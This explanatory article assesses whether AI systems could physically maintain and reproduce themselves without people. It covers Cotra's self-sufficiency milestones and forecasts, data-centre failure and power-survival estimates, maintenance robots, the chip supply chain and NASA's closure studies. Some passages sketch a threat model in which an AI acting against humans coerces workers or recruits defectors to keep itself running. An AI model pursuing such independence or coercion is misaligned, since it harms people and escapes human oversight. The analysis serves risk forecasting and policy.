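# Can AI systems maintain themselves physically, and how could the autonomy of robots be governed?

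## What it would mean for an AI system to maintain itself

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that run on machines people build, power, cool and repair. An AI system would maintain itself physically if it could do that work without people, by operating robots and factories. No AI system can do this today. Forecasters are interested in the possibility because it would end AI's dependence on human labour. It also matters to people who study catastrophic risks, because an AI system that still needed human workers would destroy itself by killing them. Laws and technical standards can restrict what robots do without a person's approval, so the possibility concerns regulators too.

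### The physical parts of an AI system

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful outputs. The weights do nothing on a disk until a computer loads them into the memory of specialised chips, which compute an answer by combining them with numbers that represent the user's request. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so a data centre (a building full of such computers) needs cooling as well as power. Large models run on many chips at once, and a network carries data between the chips and out to users.

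Some of these parts are much easier to replace than others. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on one hard drive, and anyone with access can copy it exactly. But a burnt-out chip or a failed pump has to be replaced with another physical object.

Many current products wrap the model in software that lets it act. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the word "agent" for software that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. An agent on a computer can write code or browse the web, but it needs a willing person or a machine with moving parts to tighten a bolt.

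### Robots and degrees of autonomy

Engineers call such a machine a robot only if it has some autonomy. The current vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2021), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves around, handles things or positions them. "Actuated" means that it has actuators, parts such as motors that turn energy into movement. A draft replacement, ISO (2025), keeps this wording and defines autonomy as the ability to do intended tasks without human intervention, based on sensing and current state. A remote manipulator that a person steers throughout is therefore a "robotic device", not a robot.

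Many factory robots barely meet this standard. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes autonomy from ordinary automation by how much the machine decides while it works. Engineers design a welding line and its surroundings together to prevent unexpected events, and people step in on the rare occasions when one occurs. An autonomous robot has to cope with situations that its designers did not list. It does so in a loop of seeing, thinking and acting. Sensors collect data, software uses the data to work out where the robot is and what to do next, and controllers turn that choice into motor commands. The robot's movement then changes what the sensors detect.

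The parts of this loop run at different speeds. In the textbook's example of a four-rotor drone, software searches about 30 camera frames a second for objects but updates its three-dimensional map only about twice a second. It replans the route ten times a second and corrects the flight around 200 times a second. Repair work probably needs a robot that senses and replans like this more than welding does, because the conditions of a breakdown are usually not arranged in advance.

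How much a person still decides is a matter of degree. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* attributes a scale of ten levels of autonomy to Sheridan and Verplank, and *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of work on farm robots, includes a similar scale. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the robot proposes an action and the person remains free to choose another. At level 6 the robot allows a limited time for a veto and then carries out its own decision. At level 10 it decides and acts alone. The step from level 4 to level 6 is significant because a level 6 robot goes ahead even if the person is asleep or too overworked to respond.

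Autonomy also determines how much of a person's time a robot takes up. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* contrasts a remotely controlled robot, which needs someone for the whole task, with a delivery robot, which can take orders at intervals and work unsupervised in between. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are changing the lower end of the autonomy scale. In some set-ups covered by *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a person gives a general command and a language model translates it into the robot's individual actions.

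A single autonomy score can hide the difference between what a system can do and how much control people keep over it. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* separates a hospital robot's physical abilities from the question of who sets its goals, approves risky actions and can override it. Feng and colleagues make a similar separation for software agents. They treat autonomy as something developers choose, and grade it by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. On their scale, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

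In their scheme, though, the user can be another AI. A robot's user might be an AI system in a distant data centre that controls its every movement. The robot itself would then have almost no autonomy, even though no person approves anything. ISO defines teleoperation as real-time control by a human from a remote site, which leaves this arrangement without a name. Assessing whether people are in control requires looking at the AI system and the robot together.

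### Copying, upkeep and production

Discussions of AI systems "surviving" or "replicating" tend to conflate copying software, keeping existing hardware running and making new hardware, which are very different tasks.

Copying is by far the easiest. A person, or an agent with the right access, sends the weights to another computer with suitable chips and starts the model there. This increases the number of running copies but not the number of chips in the world. A second copy protects against the failure of the first computer, but the second computer needs electricity and repairs too.

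Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, suggests in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) that AI systems without people might begin by distilling themselves, which means training smaller models to imitate larger ones. More copies would then fit onto the same chips. Sooner or later the systems would run out of such improvements and need more hardware.

Hardware needs maintenance for as long as it runs. Cotra compares this to the way a living body constantly repairs itself, and pictures AI systems operating swarms of robots that maintain the power supply and the buildings. The robots could use a stock of spare parts for a while, but once it ran out, further maintenance would require making new parts.

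In the version of self-maintenance that Cotra sketches in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, robots mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which print circuits using light. They also construct the buildings that house the chips and the plants that power them. Growth over a longer period would bring further work, such as finding new raw materials when old sources run out and dealing with pollution from the machines' own industry.

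### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI covers all three jobs. She means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died. By "indefinitely" she means until they approached hard physical limits.

Cotra's definition requires more than survival. A data centre that ran unattended for thirty years and then stopped would not meet it, and neither would one that lasted forever without growing. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* explains that roboticists sometimes distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without outside help, from self-directedness, the ability to choose one's own goals. Cotra's definition does not require self-directedness, so AI systems could meet it while following human instructions to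 the letter.

Cotra's later *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, also published in Planned Obsolescence, adds a way to measure progress. She takes one sector of the economy at a time and considers how much its output would fall if people could no longer work in it. In farming, the loss today would be 100%. Seed drills and combine harvesters can't run without people, so everyone would starve, just as they would have in the year 1000. Cotra estimates that yields would also fall by well over 90% if people had to give up the machines and farm like medieval peasants. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

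She then names three thresholds. A sector reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce something, however little. It reaches parity when losing the AI systems would hurt output more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner adds cost without improving a modern chess program's play.

Let N be a sector's normal output, M its output without people, and P its output without the machines. Adequacy means M > 0, parity means M > P, and supremacy means M > N. In farming today, M = 0 and P is less than a tenth of N.

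The threshold for parity depends on what counts as "the machines". If they include every tractor, robots would reach parity in farming by growing about a tenth of today's food unaided, so a country could pass that threshold and still starve without its farmers. Cotra's own wording concerns the loss of the AI systems, so farmers would presumably keep their tractors. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 Redwood Research post with forecasts, takes parity to mean that a sector would do better to fire all its people than to go back to the AI of 2020. Farmers managed well with the AI of 2020, so on this reading P is close to today's harvest and the threshold is far higher.

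Cotra applies the thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production. Production includes chips, chip factories, the makers of their equipment, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI systems. Supremacy in production is well beyond what she calls "barely self-sufficient AI". Adequacy in production is closer to it but not quite the same, because production could be adequate while the AI population shrank. This would happen if, for example, machines alone could make 1,000 chips a year while 10,000 wore out.

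### Why deployment matters as well as ability

An AI system might have every skill it needed to maintain itself and still depend on people, because people had never handed over the work. In Cotra's example, humans go on building and maintaining power plants themselves and then all die. Capable AI systems might then struggle to build and position enough robots before the grid fails.

This separates Cotra's milestone from definitions based on ability alone. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed such a definition for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most mental work. Coinlive reported that Buterin would call an AI system AGI if it could carry on civilisation by itself after all humans had vanished and it had been placed in robot bodies. His test assumes the robots are provided, while Cotra's milestone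 requires that they already exist or that the AI systems can build them in time.

Cotra thinks the difference will not last long in practice. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI systems had the abilities. Her prediction depends on what companies and governments choose to do. For example, a law that kept people in charge of power plants would delay self-sufficiency even if it did not slow AI research.

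It may also be hard to tell when machines have reached the milestone. Nobody would hand a sector over to machines as soon as they could barely run it, so they could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do a great deal, people do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and no one knows how replaceable those people are.

### Weaker milestones

Cotra regards some of the stages before complete independence as more useful for policy. These stages differ in how many people the AI systems still need and how much those people have to know. She gives an example in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans*, an interview with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. In it, a thousand people without special training wear head-mounted cameras and earpieces and do the physical work that an AI system tells them to do.

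Lee accepts the idea but disputes the number, and expects it would take tens of millions of people. He thinks an AI system could in theory run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace people at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse. Cotra replied that she had in mind millions of robots, with thousands of people filling the gaps. Lee rejected that too, because even if a robot at a mine in Chile can do 99% of the job, someone still has to be there for the rest, and the same is true of many other places. He was unsure whether the total would be millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep the current AI population going.

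The earpiece arrangement also assumes that the AI system knows what to tell untrained workers, who can do the job only as well as they are instructed. As AI Impacts points out, much of the knowledge that keeps data centres supplied is tacit, meaning that workers have learned it through practice and have not written it down.

The number of people an AI system still needs to maintain itself matters for security. If it needs millions, a system acting against human interests would have to get the consent of a large part of an economy, or coerce it. Cotra worries that if a few hundred were enough, the system could get them by threatening people or finding willing defectors.

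### The forecasts

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. For example, she thought that if a plague killed all humans in the first quarter of 2036, AI systems could probably survive and keep growing for centuries. Lee gives self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

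Cotra's later milestones imply a date well before 2036. According to a Redwood Research post, her median for parity in AI production is mid-2032, and a sector cannot reach parity without having reached adequacy. The same post gives a median of late 2034 for a broader milestone that includes the ability to win wars. Its forecasts mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI, so they are of limited use for judging what such action could achieve.

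None of these dates comes from a calculation that others could check. Cotra calls hers best guesses, and Lee said it was hard to put a number on it before giving his. The dates also don't depend entirely on familiar kinds of robots, since Cotra allows for very intelligent AI systems inventing small, partly biological machines that can reproduce. Lee thinks that route could take decades to develop.

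Much of the disagreement is about robot bodies. Before the interview, Lee had said he would not be surprised if AI systems had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doubts there will be enough robots that are cheap and durable enough and have good enough hands. Over the next two to three years, he would watch how many humanoid (roughly human-shaped) robots companies make, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. Cotra would also watch the number of robots and how good their hands are, and she wants a map of the whole AI supply chain that shows which jobs people still do.

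## What a data centre needs, and how long it would run without people

An AI data centre has a small staff for its size. *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs*, from the Australian Computer Society's news site, cites an estimate that a typical site has 15 to 300 workers, or about one for every US$33 million invested. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, a $50 billion project, should have about 1,000 permanent jobs.

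Electricians maintain the power supply and backup generators, mechanics and plumbers maintain the pumps and chillers, technicians replace cables and servers, and engineers watch for faults from their desks. A data centre's headcount leaves out the people elsewhere who keep it running, such as power station crews, fuel drivers and the manufacturers' repair staff, so it is a poor guide to how long the site would run if all these people were gone.

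### How often the chips fail

Most published failure data comes from training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware caused 78% of them. Of the 678 interruptions, GPU memory caused 155, faulty GPU computation 50, switches and network cables 36, and cooling two.

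Meta's engineers saw a failure every 18 minutes when running 100,000 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites a lower estimate of one failure every 30 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

These numbers overstate how fragile the hardware would be for an AI system that only had to keep running. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips work in step, so one failure stops the whole job. A finished model needs only enough chips for one copy, and a fault in one copy's chips doesn't stop the others. Training can also be made less fragile. Salpekar and colleagues split the job into groups so that the rest carry on when one fails, which raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

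Some interruptions also occur when no part is broken. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures without replacing hardware, reports that restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. In a separate study with 256 GPUs, the share was 73%. Software can restart jobs without anyone entering the building, and it can also do much of the diagnosis. When Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, their software identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time.

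Other faults still took up people's time. At Meta, 37 interruptions involved incorrect calculations, in some cases without any error message. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of records from Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. One memory fault there lasted 17 days because there was no monitoring to trigger a reset. An AI system could presumably watch for such faults itself, but it would still need a person or a robot to replace a dead chip.

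The number of chips that fail permanently in a year is hard to estimate. If each of Meta's servers held the usual eight GPUs, faults in the GPUs themselves interrupted the job about three times a year for every 100 GPUs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites far higher hardware failure rates at IBM, of 2 to 5% a month, which compounds to 22 to 46% over a year. Many of those failures required repair by the vendor. Rates also change within a single cluster, and *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a sevenfold variation in one with 16,000 GPUs.

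### Servers that nobody touched

Microsoft has tested what happens to servers when no one can reach them. In 2018 its Project Natick team sank a sealed steel tube of servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it on the seabed for two years. Microsoft counted 864 servers, but DatacenterDynamics gives 855. It says they ran unattended for 25 months and eight days, with another 135 in an ordinary data centre for comparison. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center*, six of the 855 failed, against eight of the 135 on land. About 0.3% therefore failed each year under water, and 2.8% on land.

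The team suspected that the sealed servers did better because the tube contained dry nitrogen, which corrodes metal less than oxygen does, and because nobody was there to bump into them. The steady temperature of the sea may also have helped. The trial changed all of these at once, so its results can't separate their effects. The result also rests on just 14 failures, and the servers predate today's much hotter AI hardware. Still, the trial is good evidence that servers can last for years without maintenance, and that people doing repairs may cause some of the failures on land.

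Microsoft concluded from Natick that the operator of a "lights-out" data centre, which has no staff inside, could switch off failed servers, leave them in place and replace the whole set about every five years. But Natick left only the servers unattended, and people kept running the Orkney grid that powered them. Microsoft has since ended the project, though Noelle Walsh, who heads its data centre operations, said it had worked.

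### Two illustrative calculations

A simple model shows why the servers may not be what stops an unattended data centre. Suppose that chips fail independently, at a constant rate of 9% a year, and that nobody replaces them. The 9% is an illustrative figure within the range above. If the hall starts with N0 chips, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N0·e^(−0.09t)

Half the chips would have failed after about 7.7 years (e^(−0.09t) = 1/2, so t = ln 2 / 0.09). After five years, 64% would still work. The model probably underestimates failures among old chips, because it assumes they are no more likely to fail than new ones. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years, so failures might speed up before half the chips are gone.

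Suppose that the hall also needs power, cooling and a network, that each fails on average once a year, and that nobody repairs them, so the first failure stops everything. If the failures are independent and equally likely at any time, their rates add up to three a year. The hall would then run for about four months on average, with a 5% chance (e^(−3)) of lasting a full year. After four months about 97% of the chips would still work, but they would lack power, cooling or a network connection.

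Spare equipment helps less than one might expect. If the hall had two copies of each system running side by side and needed only one of each, it would last 0.7 years on average. With only one copy of each system, each would have to run for about 23 years between failures for the hall to last 7.7 years on average.

The once-a-year rate is invented, but Delta's records suggest that it isn't absurd. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days. Cui and colleagues attribute three to the network, two to the file system, two to maintenance and one to a tornado that disturbed the power supply. None came from a GPU. Excluding maintenance, that is about 2.6 outages a year, close to the three in the example. Some of these outages may have needed only a restart, though, which an AI system might manage alone.

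### Networking and cooling

Network parts rarely fail. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, for the switches that connect each rack of servers to the rest of the network. Each month, 0.057% of the links between servers and these switches fail, and 0.051% of the switches crash or have a critical error. Both rates come to less than 1% a year. One failed switch can cut off many healthy servers, so Alibaba connects each server to two switches. A data hall built this way would lose capacity gradually, as it does when chips fail.

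A cooling failure leaves less time to react. In a typical liquid-cooled hall, pumps push coolant past the chips, and chillers or cooling towers release the heat outdoors. If the pumps stop, the chips overheat within minutes at most, then slow down or switch off. Over months, filters clog, coolant leaks and bearings wear out. Towers that cool by evaporation also need a constant supply of fresh water, usually from a utility that itself needs staff and electricity.

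Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions at Meta, probably because technicians maintain it well and fix most problems before the chips get hot. The low count is therefore weak evidence that cooling would keep working without them. An unattended AI system could run for longer by shutting down most of its chips, since fewer chips need fewer working pumps. It could also start with a simpler design, such as Natick's, which used the cold sea and no fresh water and would suit a site on the coast.

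### How long the power would last

When the grid fails, batteries power a data centre for the first few minutes, then diesel generators take over. Operators commonly keep enough fuel on site for one to three days at full load. An AI system that shut down nine-tenths of its load might make two days of fuel last nearly three weeks, but by then the engines would probably need fresh oil. Some new AI sites have their own gas turbines instead, but those depend on a pipeline.

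The grid would probably not last much longer than the diesel. Nobody has tested how long a large grid can run without operators, so the times below are rough estimates based on how each type of plant gets its fuel and what makes it shut down.

| Type of plant | Fuel or energy at hand | What would probably stop it | Rough time without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | Weeks of coal in the yard, but often a day or less in the bunkers that feed the boiler | Nobody moves coal from the yard to the bunkers | Hours to a day or two |
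| Gas | Usually little on site; a pipeline supplies it | Falling pipeline pressure, or an automatic shutdown that nobody resets | Hours to a couple of weeks |
| Nuclear | Often more than a year of fuel in the reactor | An automatic shutdown after a fault or a disturbance on the grid | Days to weeks |
| Hydroelectric | Water behind the dam | A blocked intake, a mechanical fault or the loss of the grid | Weeks to months, sometimes longer |
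| Wind and solar | No fuel needed | The loss of the grid, then faults in one unit after another | As long as the grid lasts; years for some units that can run alone |

A power plant that could run for a year may still shut down if the rest of the grid fails. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. Automatic controls correct small mismatches, but people plan which plants will run and bring in replacements when one stops. If the coal plants stopped on the first day and some gas plants followed, the remaining plants might not meet demand. Protective equipment would then disconnect customers, power lines and finally the plants themselves. Nuclear reactors normally shut down when they lose their connection to the grid. Most solar farms also switch off, because their electronics need a signal from the grid to follow.

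Without people, a grid that depends on coal and gas would probably fail within hours or days. One with a lot of hydroelectric power might last for weeks. If everyone had died, demand would fall, which would save fuel but might upset the balance between supply and demand in the first few hours. Restarting a grid after a complete collapse is difficult even with experienced crews at the plants and substations.

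These estimates assume that the operators' desk work goes undone. A capable AI system with access to the control computers could schedule power plants and reroute power. That might keep a hydroelectric grid running considerably longer, but it wouldn't supply coal plants with fuel.

Solar panels and batteries on site would remove the need for fuel and the grid. In a sunny place, panels produce on average about a quarter of their maximum output, so a data centre that draws a constant 100 megawatts would need panels rated at 400 megawatts. It would also need batteries holding 1,400 megawatt-hours to get through 14 hours of darkness or weak sun. Both figures ignore losses, and a week of cloud or a dark winter would require more unless the AI system did less work at those times.

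Such a plant would also be less vulnerable to single faults. It would have many panels and many separate inverters, the devices that convert the panels' current into the kind most equipment uses, so one fault would remove only a small part of the supply. Batteries and inverters often last ten years or more. Natick's experience is somewhat encouraging. The Orkney grid that powered it ran on wind, solar and experimental green sources, and Microsoft's team said the servers did well on what most land-based data centres would consider an unreliable supply.

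With solar power and batteries, a site could plausibly have electricity for years rather than days, as long as the equipment could run without a grid signal. The cooling and the network would still need repairs. In the illustrative hall above, a power supply that never failed would raise the average life only from four months to six.

### What robots did in data centres by late 2026

An AI system could escape these limits if robots did the repairs. By 2026, the robots in regular use at data centres mostly moved or inspected things. The operator Novva uses Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, at its site in Utah (Jacobs, *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*). The robots patrol the building, take thermal images and alert technicians to overheating power units or failing cooling systems, which people then repair. In March 2026, Fortune quoted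 a Boston Dynamics director on a "huge, huge uptick" in interest from data centres.

Meta is testing robots on maintenance work. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED, describes a pair of two-armed robots from Watney Robotics that have practised cabling in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. They work under supervision and are slower than people. Meta is also testing an arm from Kinova that switches servers off and on again and, in Ohio, machines from ABB that remove and reinsert components. One Meta worker thought that a successful cable-swapping system could eventually remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles.

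That is one worker's guess about a system that doesn't yet work well enough. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Its inventory robots struggle with corners and cables, and their grayscale cameras can't tell a red warning light from a green one. Workers have to carry some of the robots between buildings. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution".

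Microsoft's researchers have shown that robots can make the finer movements under test conditions. The web page of Microsoft's *CRAFT* robotics group describes a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200, which is closely related to the system that Meta's robots cannot handle. In another experiment, one arm parted the cables with a tool inspired by chopsticks while a second arm plugged in a transceiver, the part that connects a cable to a switch. The group wants to build data centres that maintain themselves. It reports a "high success rate" for the connectors but gives no figure and no results from a working data centre.

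None of these projects uses a robot to replace a coolant pump, rebuild a generator or repair a high-voltage transformer. It makes sense for companies to begin with cables and servers, since those jobs are frequent, similar and close together. But by the reasoning above, power or cooling failures would stop an unattended site first, so a robot that could do every cabling job at Altoona would add little to the time the site could run without people. Meta still wants more tradespeople, and has started programmes to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year.

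Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, lists 21 technologies that AI systems would need to survive on their own, and treats diagnosing a fault, repairing it and supplying the spare part as separate problems. Software already finds most faults in Meta's data centres, but robots make only a few repairs in trials, and spare parts come from factories that depend on people. Yamakawa concludes that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century, but he got his difficulty ratings by asking language models, so the estimate deserves little weight.

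### Data centres in orbit

A data centre in orbit would have sunlight and no weather, but people couldn't easily reach it to make repairs. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design study, proposes robot arms with overlapping reach, mobile robots that bring them parts, and at least one complete spare robot, or the equivalent in modules, for each service area. The arms could repair the mobile robots. If all of that failed, a visiting spacecraft would replace the whole set of robots, and people would step in only as a last resort.

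The study also calculates how much the spare robots would help, assuming there are four robots, each works 95% of the time, and any two are enough for critical repairs. The chance that fewer than two are working is 0.05^4 + 4 × 0.95 × 0.05^3, or about 0.0005. The robots could therefore do critical repairs 99.95% of the time, or all but about four hours a year.

The study calls this optimistic. Robots that share software, rails, a tool store or a power supply can all fail together, and then the spares are useless. The study also assumes that a robot works 95% of the time, which depends on repairing it whenever it breaks. With no new parts from Earth, that figure would fall year by year.

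## The supply chain behind chips and spare parts

AI chips are probably the hardest to make of the spare parts that robots would need to keep a data centre running. The blogger manishklach estimates that a chip spends about three months in the factory and another two to four weeks in packaging and testing. Before that, the silicon goes from a quarry to a smelter, a chemical plant and a wafer maker, often in different countries.

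### From quartz to purified silicon

Chips consist mostly of silicon, which is abundant. Smelters heat quartz or quartzite with carbon in electric furnaces to make silicon metal. *Silicon* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, estimates that China produced about 4 million of the 4.6 million tonnes of silicon metal made outside the United States in 2025.

Chemical plants then turn the metal into a gas, distil the gas and grow very pure solid silicon, called polysilicon, from it. *China Plans to Dominate a Key Semiconductor Material* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, describes polysilicon as the base material for wafers in nearly every chip factory. Most polysilicon goes into solar panels. In ITIF's list of leading producers for 2024, six Chinese companies account for about 2.2 million tonnes. The other three, Wacker of Germany, OCI of South Korea and Hemlock of the United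 States, account for about 175,000. But Chinese companies don't yet dominate the purer grade used for chips.

That grade is hard to make. Hemlock advertises a purity of "up to 12 nines", or 99.9999999999%, but Bernreuter Research's *A silicon purity of 12N only exists in the world of marketers* argues that no production process reaches it.

Cotra's sketch of self-sufficient AI has robots mining high-purity quartz and turning it into wafers. The silicon in a wafer actually comes from more ordinary rock, and the purest quartz goes into the crucible that holds the silicon while it melts. Wafer makers dip a seed crystal into the melt, which is over 1,400°C, and slowly pull it up while turning it to form a single large crystal. An impure crucible would contaminate the silicon, and each crucible can be used only once. According to the American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing*, roughly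 70 to 90% of the quartz for these crucibles comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina.

Two companies produce high-purity quartz at Spruce Pine, according to Goodin's (2026) US Geological Survey report, *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*. They crush, wash and sort the rock, then purify it with chemicals and heat. At least one sends its product overseas for more processing. In April 2025 China announced reserves of over 35 million tonnes, but early tests reached 99.995 to 99.998% purity, compared with more than 99.999% at Spruce Pine. Manufacturers could also use quartz crystals grown in a factory, but rarely do because of the price. AI systems that lost access to Spruce Pine's quartz might therefore have an expensive alternative.

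The loss of one step in a supply chain might also go unnoticed for a while. Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production* reports that when a storm stopped work at Spruce Pine in 2024, TSMC, Samsung and other chipmakers expected no serious disruption because they had enough stock. Stocks like these make it hard to tell from a few months of normal output whether a supply chain can do without one of its steps.

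### From wafer to working server

Wafer makers slice the crystal into discs 300 millimetres across and polish them. A chip factory, or fab, then builds the circuits in layers. For each layer, it coats the wafer, prints a pattern with light, and etches away or adds material where the pattern allows. An advanced chip takes about a thousand steps.

The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only ASML's machines can supply for mass production. In each machine, a laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. The hot tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and very smooth mirrors focus it onto the wafer. AI chips also need fast memory, which Korean and American companies make by stacking memory chips. Packaging plants mount the processor and the memory side by side on a common base, and assemblers build the result into servers.

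No published survey compares automation along the whole chain, so the last two columns below are a rough guide based on how such plants usually work.

| Step | Main companies and places | What machines mostly do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz and silicon | Spruce Pine for crucible quartz; China for silicon metal; Germany, the US and Japan for much chip-grade polysilicon | Crushing, heating, distilling | Drive mining vehicles, tend furnaces, repair equipment |
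| Wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco in Japan; others in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea | Crystal growth, slicing, polishing, inspection | Prepare furnaces, handle faults, maintain tools |
| EUV machines | ASML in the Netherlands, with mirrors and lasers from Germany | Precision machining and measurement | Assemble and align the machines, install and service them at fabs |
| Fabrication | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Carrying wafers on overhead tracks, processing them, scheduling | Replace worn parts, trace defects, adjust the process |
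| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea; Micron of the US | Much the same as in fabrication, plus stacking | Much the same as in fabrication |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC and ASE, mostly in Taiwan | Placing, bonding, electrical tests | Set up new products, repair tools, investigate failures |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, in Asia and North America | Soldering parts onto boards, running tests | Fit boards, cables and cooling pipes |

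A fab that looks almost empty can still depend on its staff. Lee suspects that machines already do most routine tasks in fabs, and that companies keep night-shift staff because the machines sometimes need fixing. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe an early "unmanned" factory with the same limitation, where the Japanese company Fanuc planned to have robots build other robots. Fanuc still expected to need 100 supervisory staff for a first-year output worth $70 million, and 200 once output reached $300 million, though this would have meant fewer people per robot.

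The chain also includes many suppliers not listed in the table. For example, Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes nearly all of the insulating film in the boards that carry advanced processors. Besides chips, repair robots need motors, bearings and precision gears. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines the supply of such parts.

### Closure, from von Neumann to NASA

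Long before modern AI, engineers studied whether machines could make all their own parts. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, with its instructions on a memory tape. The machine picks up parts one at a time, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the right ones until it has built a copy of its own body. Then it copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on.

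The machine uses the tape in two ways. It follows the instructions to build the body, then copies the tape as it is, so the tape doesn't have to describe itself. This answers an objection from some people who thought self-reproduction was logically impossible. They argued that a machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann later proved that self-reproduction was possible in a simplified world, a grid of squares that each take one of 29 states and change according to their neighbours.

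NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the record of a 1980 summer study, points out that von Neumann's proof assumes the machine is supplied with complicated parts, already made. The study proposed a factory on the Moon that could copy itself from lunar soil. It would start from a 100-ton "seed" with robots to mine the soil, a chemical plant to extract the elements, and workshops to make and assemble the parts.

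They used "closure" to mean such a system's ability to supply its own needs, and divided it into three kinds. Matter closure means that the machines can make every part they contain from the available raw materials. Energy closure means that they can produce enough power, in the right form, to do so. Information closure means that they can direct the whole process without outside control. A robot factory that made all its own parts but needed engineers on Earth to direct it would lack information closure. The machines also have to make enough of each part, and fast enough.

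Filling one gap in closure often creates another. If a factory can't make ball bearings, its designers can add a bearing machine, but the new machine has parts of its own. NASA's team noted that this process ends only if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new kind of part. Let r be that average, and suppose the first design has 1,000 kinds of parts. The total is then

1,000 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − r)

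Suppose a factory starts with a list of 1,000 kinds of parts, and the machines needed to make each kind add an average of r new kinds to the list. At r = 0.5 the factory needs 2,000 kinds of parts, and at r = 0.9 it needs 10,000. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. Standard parts keep r low, since one size of bolt can go into many machines. NASA's team thought a system that makes all its own parts was possible in principle, but they did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

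They were able to calculate how much soil it would take. The mass of soil needed to get enough of one element for a kilogram of product is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the product, I its share of the soil, and E the fraction that the process recovers, which they set at 93%. Lunar soil is 6.8% aluminium, so a product that is one-tenth aluminium needs only about 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up just 14.4 parts per million. A product that is 1% copper would need about 750 kilograms.

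NASA's team found that a factory built from the 84 elements used in American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of its own mass. A simpler design with 18 elements needed 45 kilograms. Every design reached 90% closure with 14 kilograms or less, so most of the processing was for the last 10%. The team suggested importing that 10% from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. They are named by analogy with vitamin C, which humans need but can't make.

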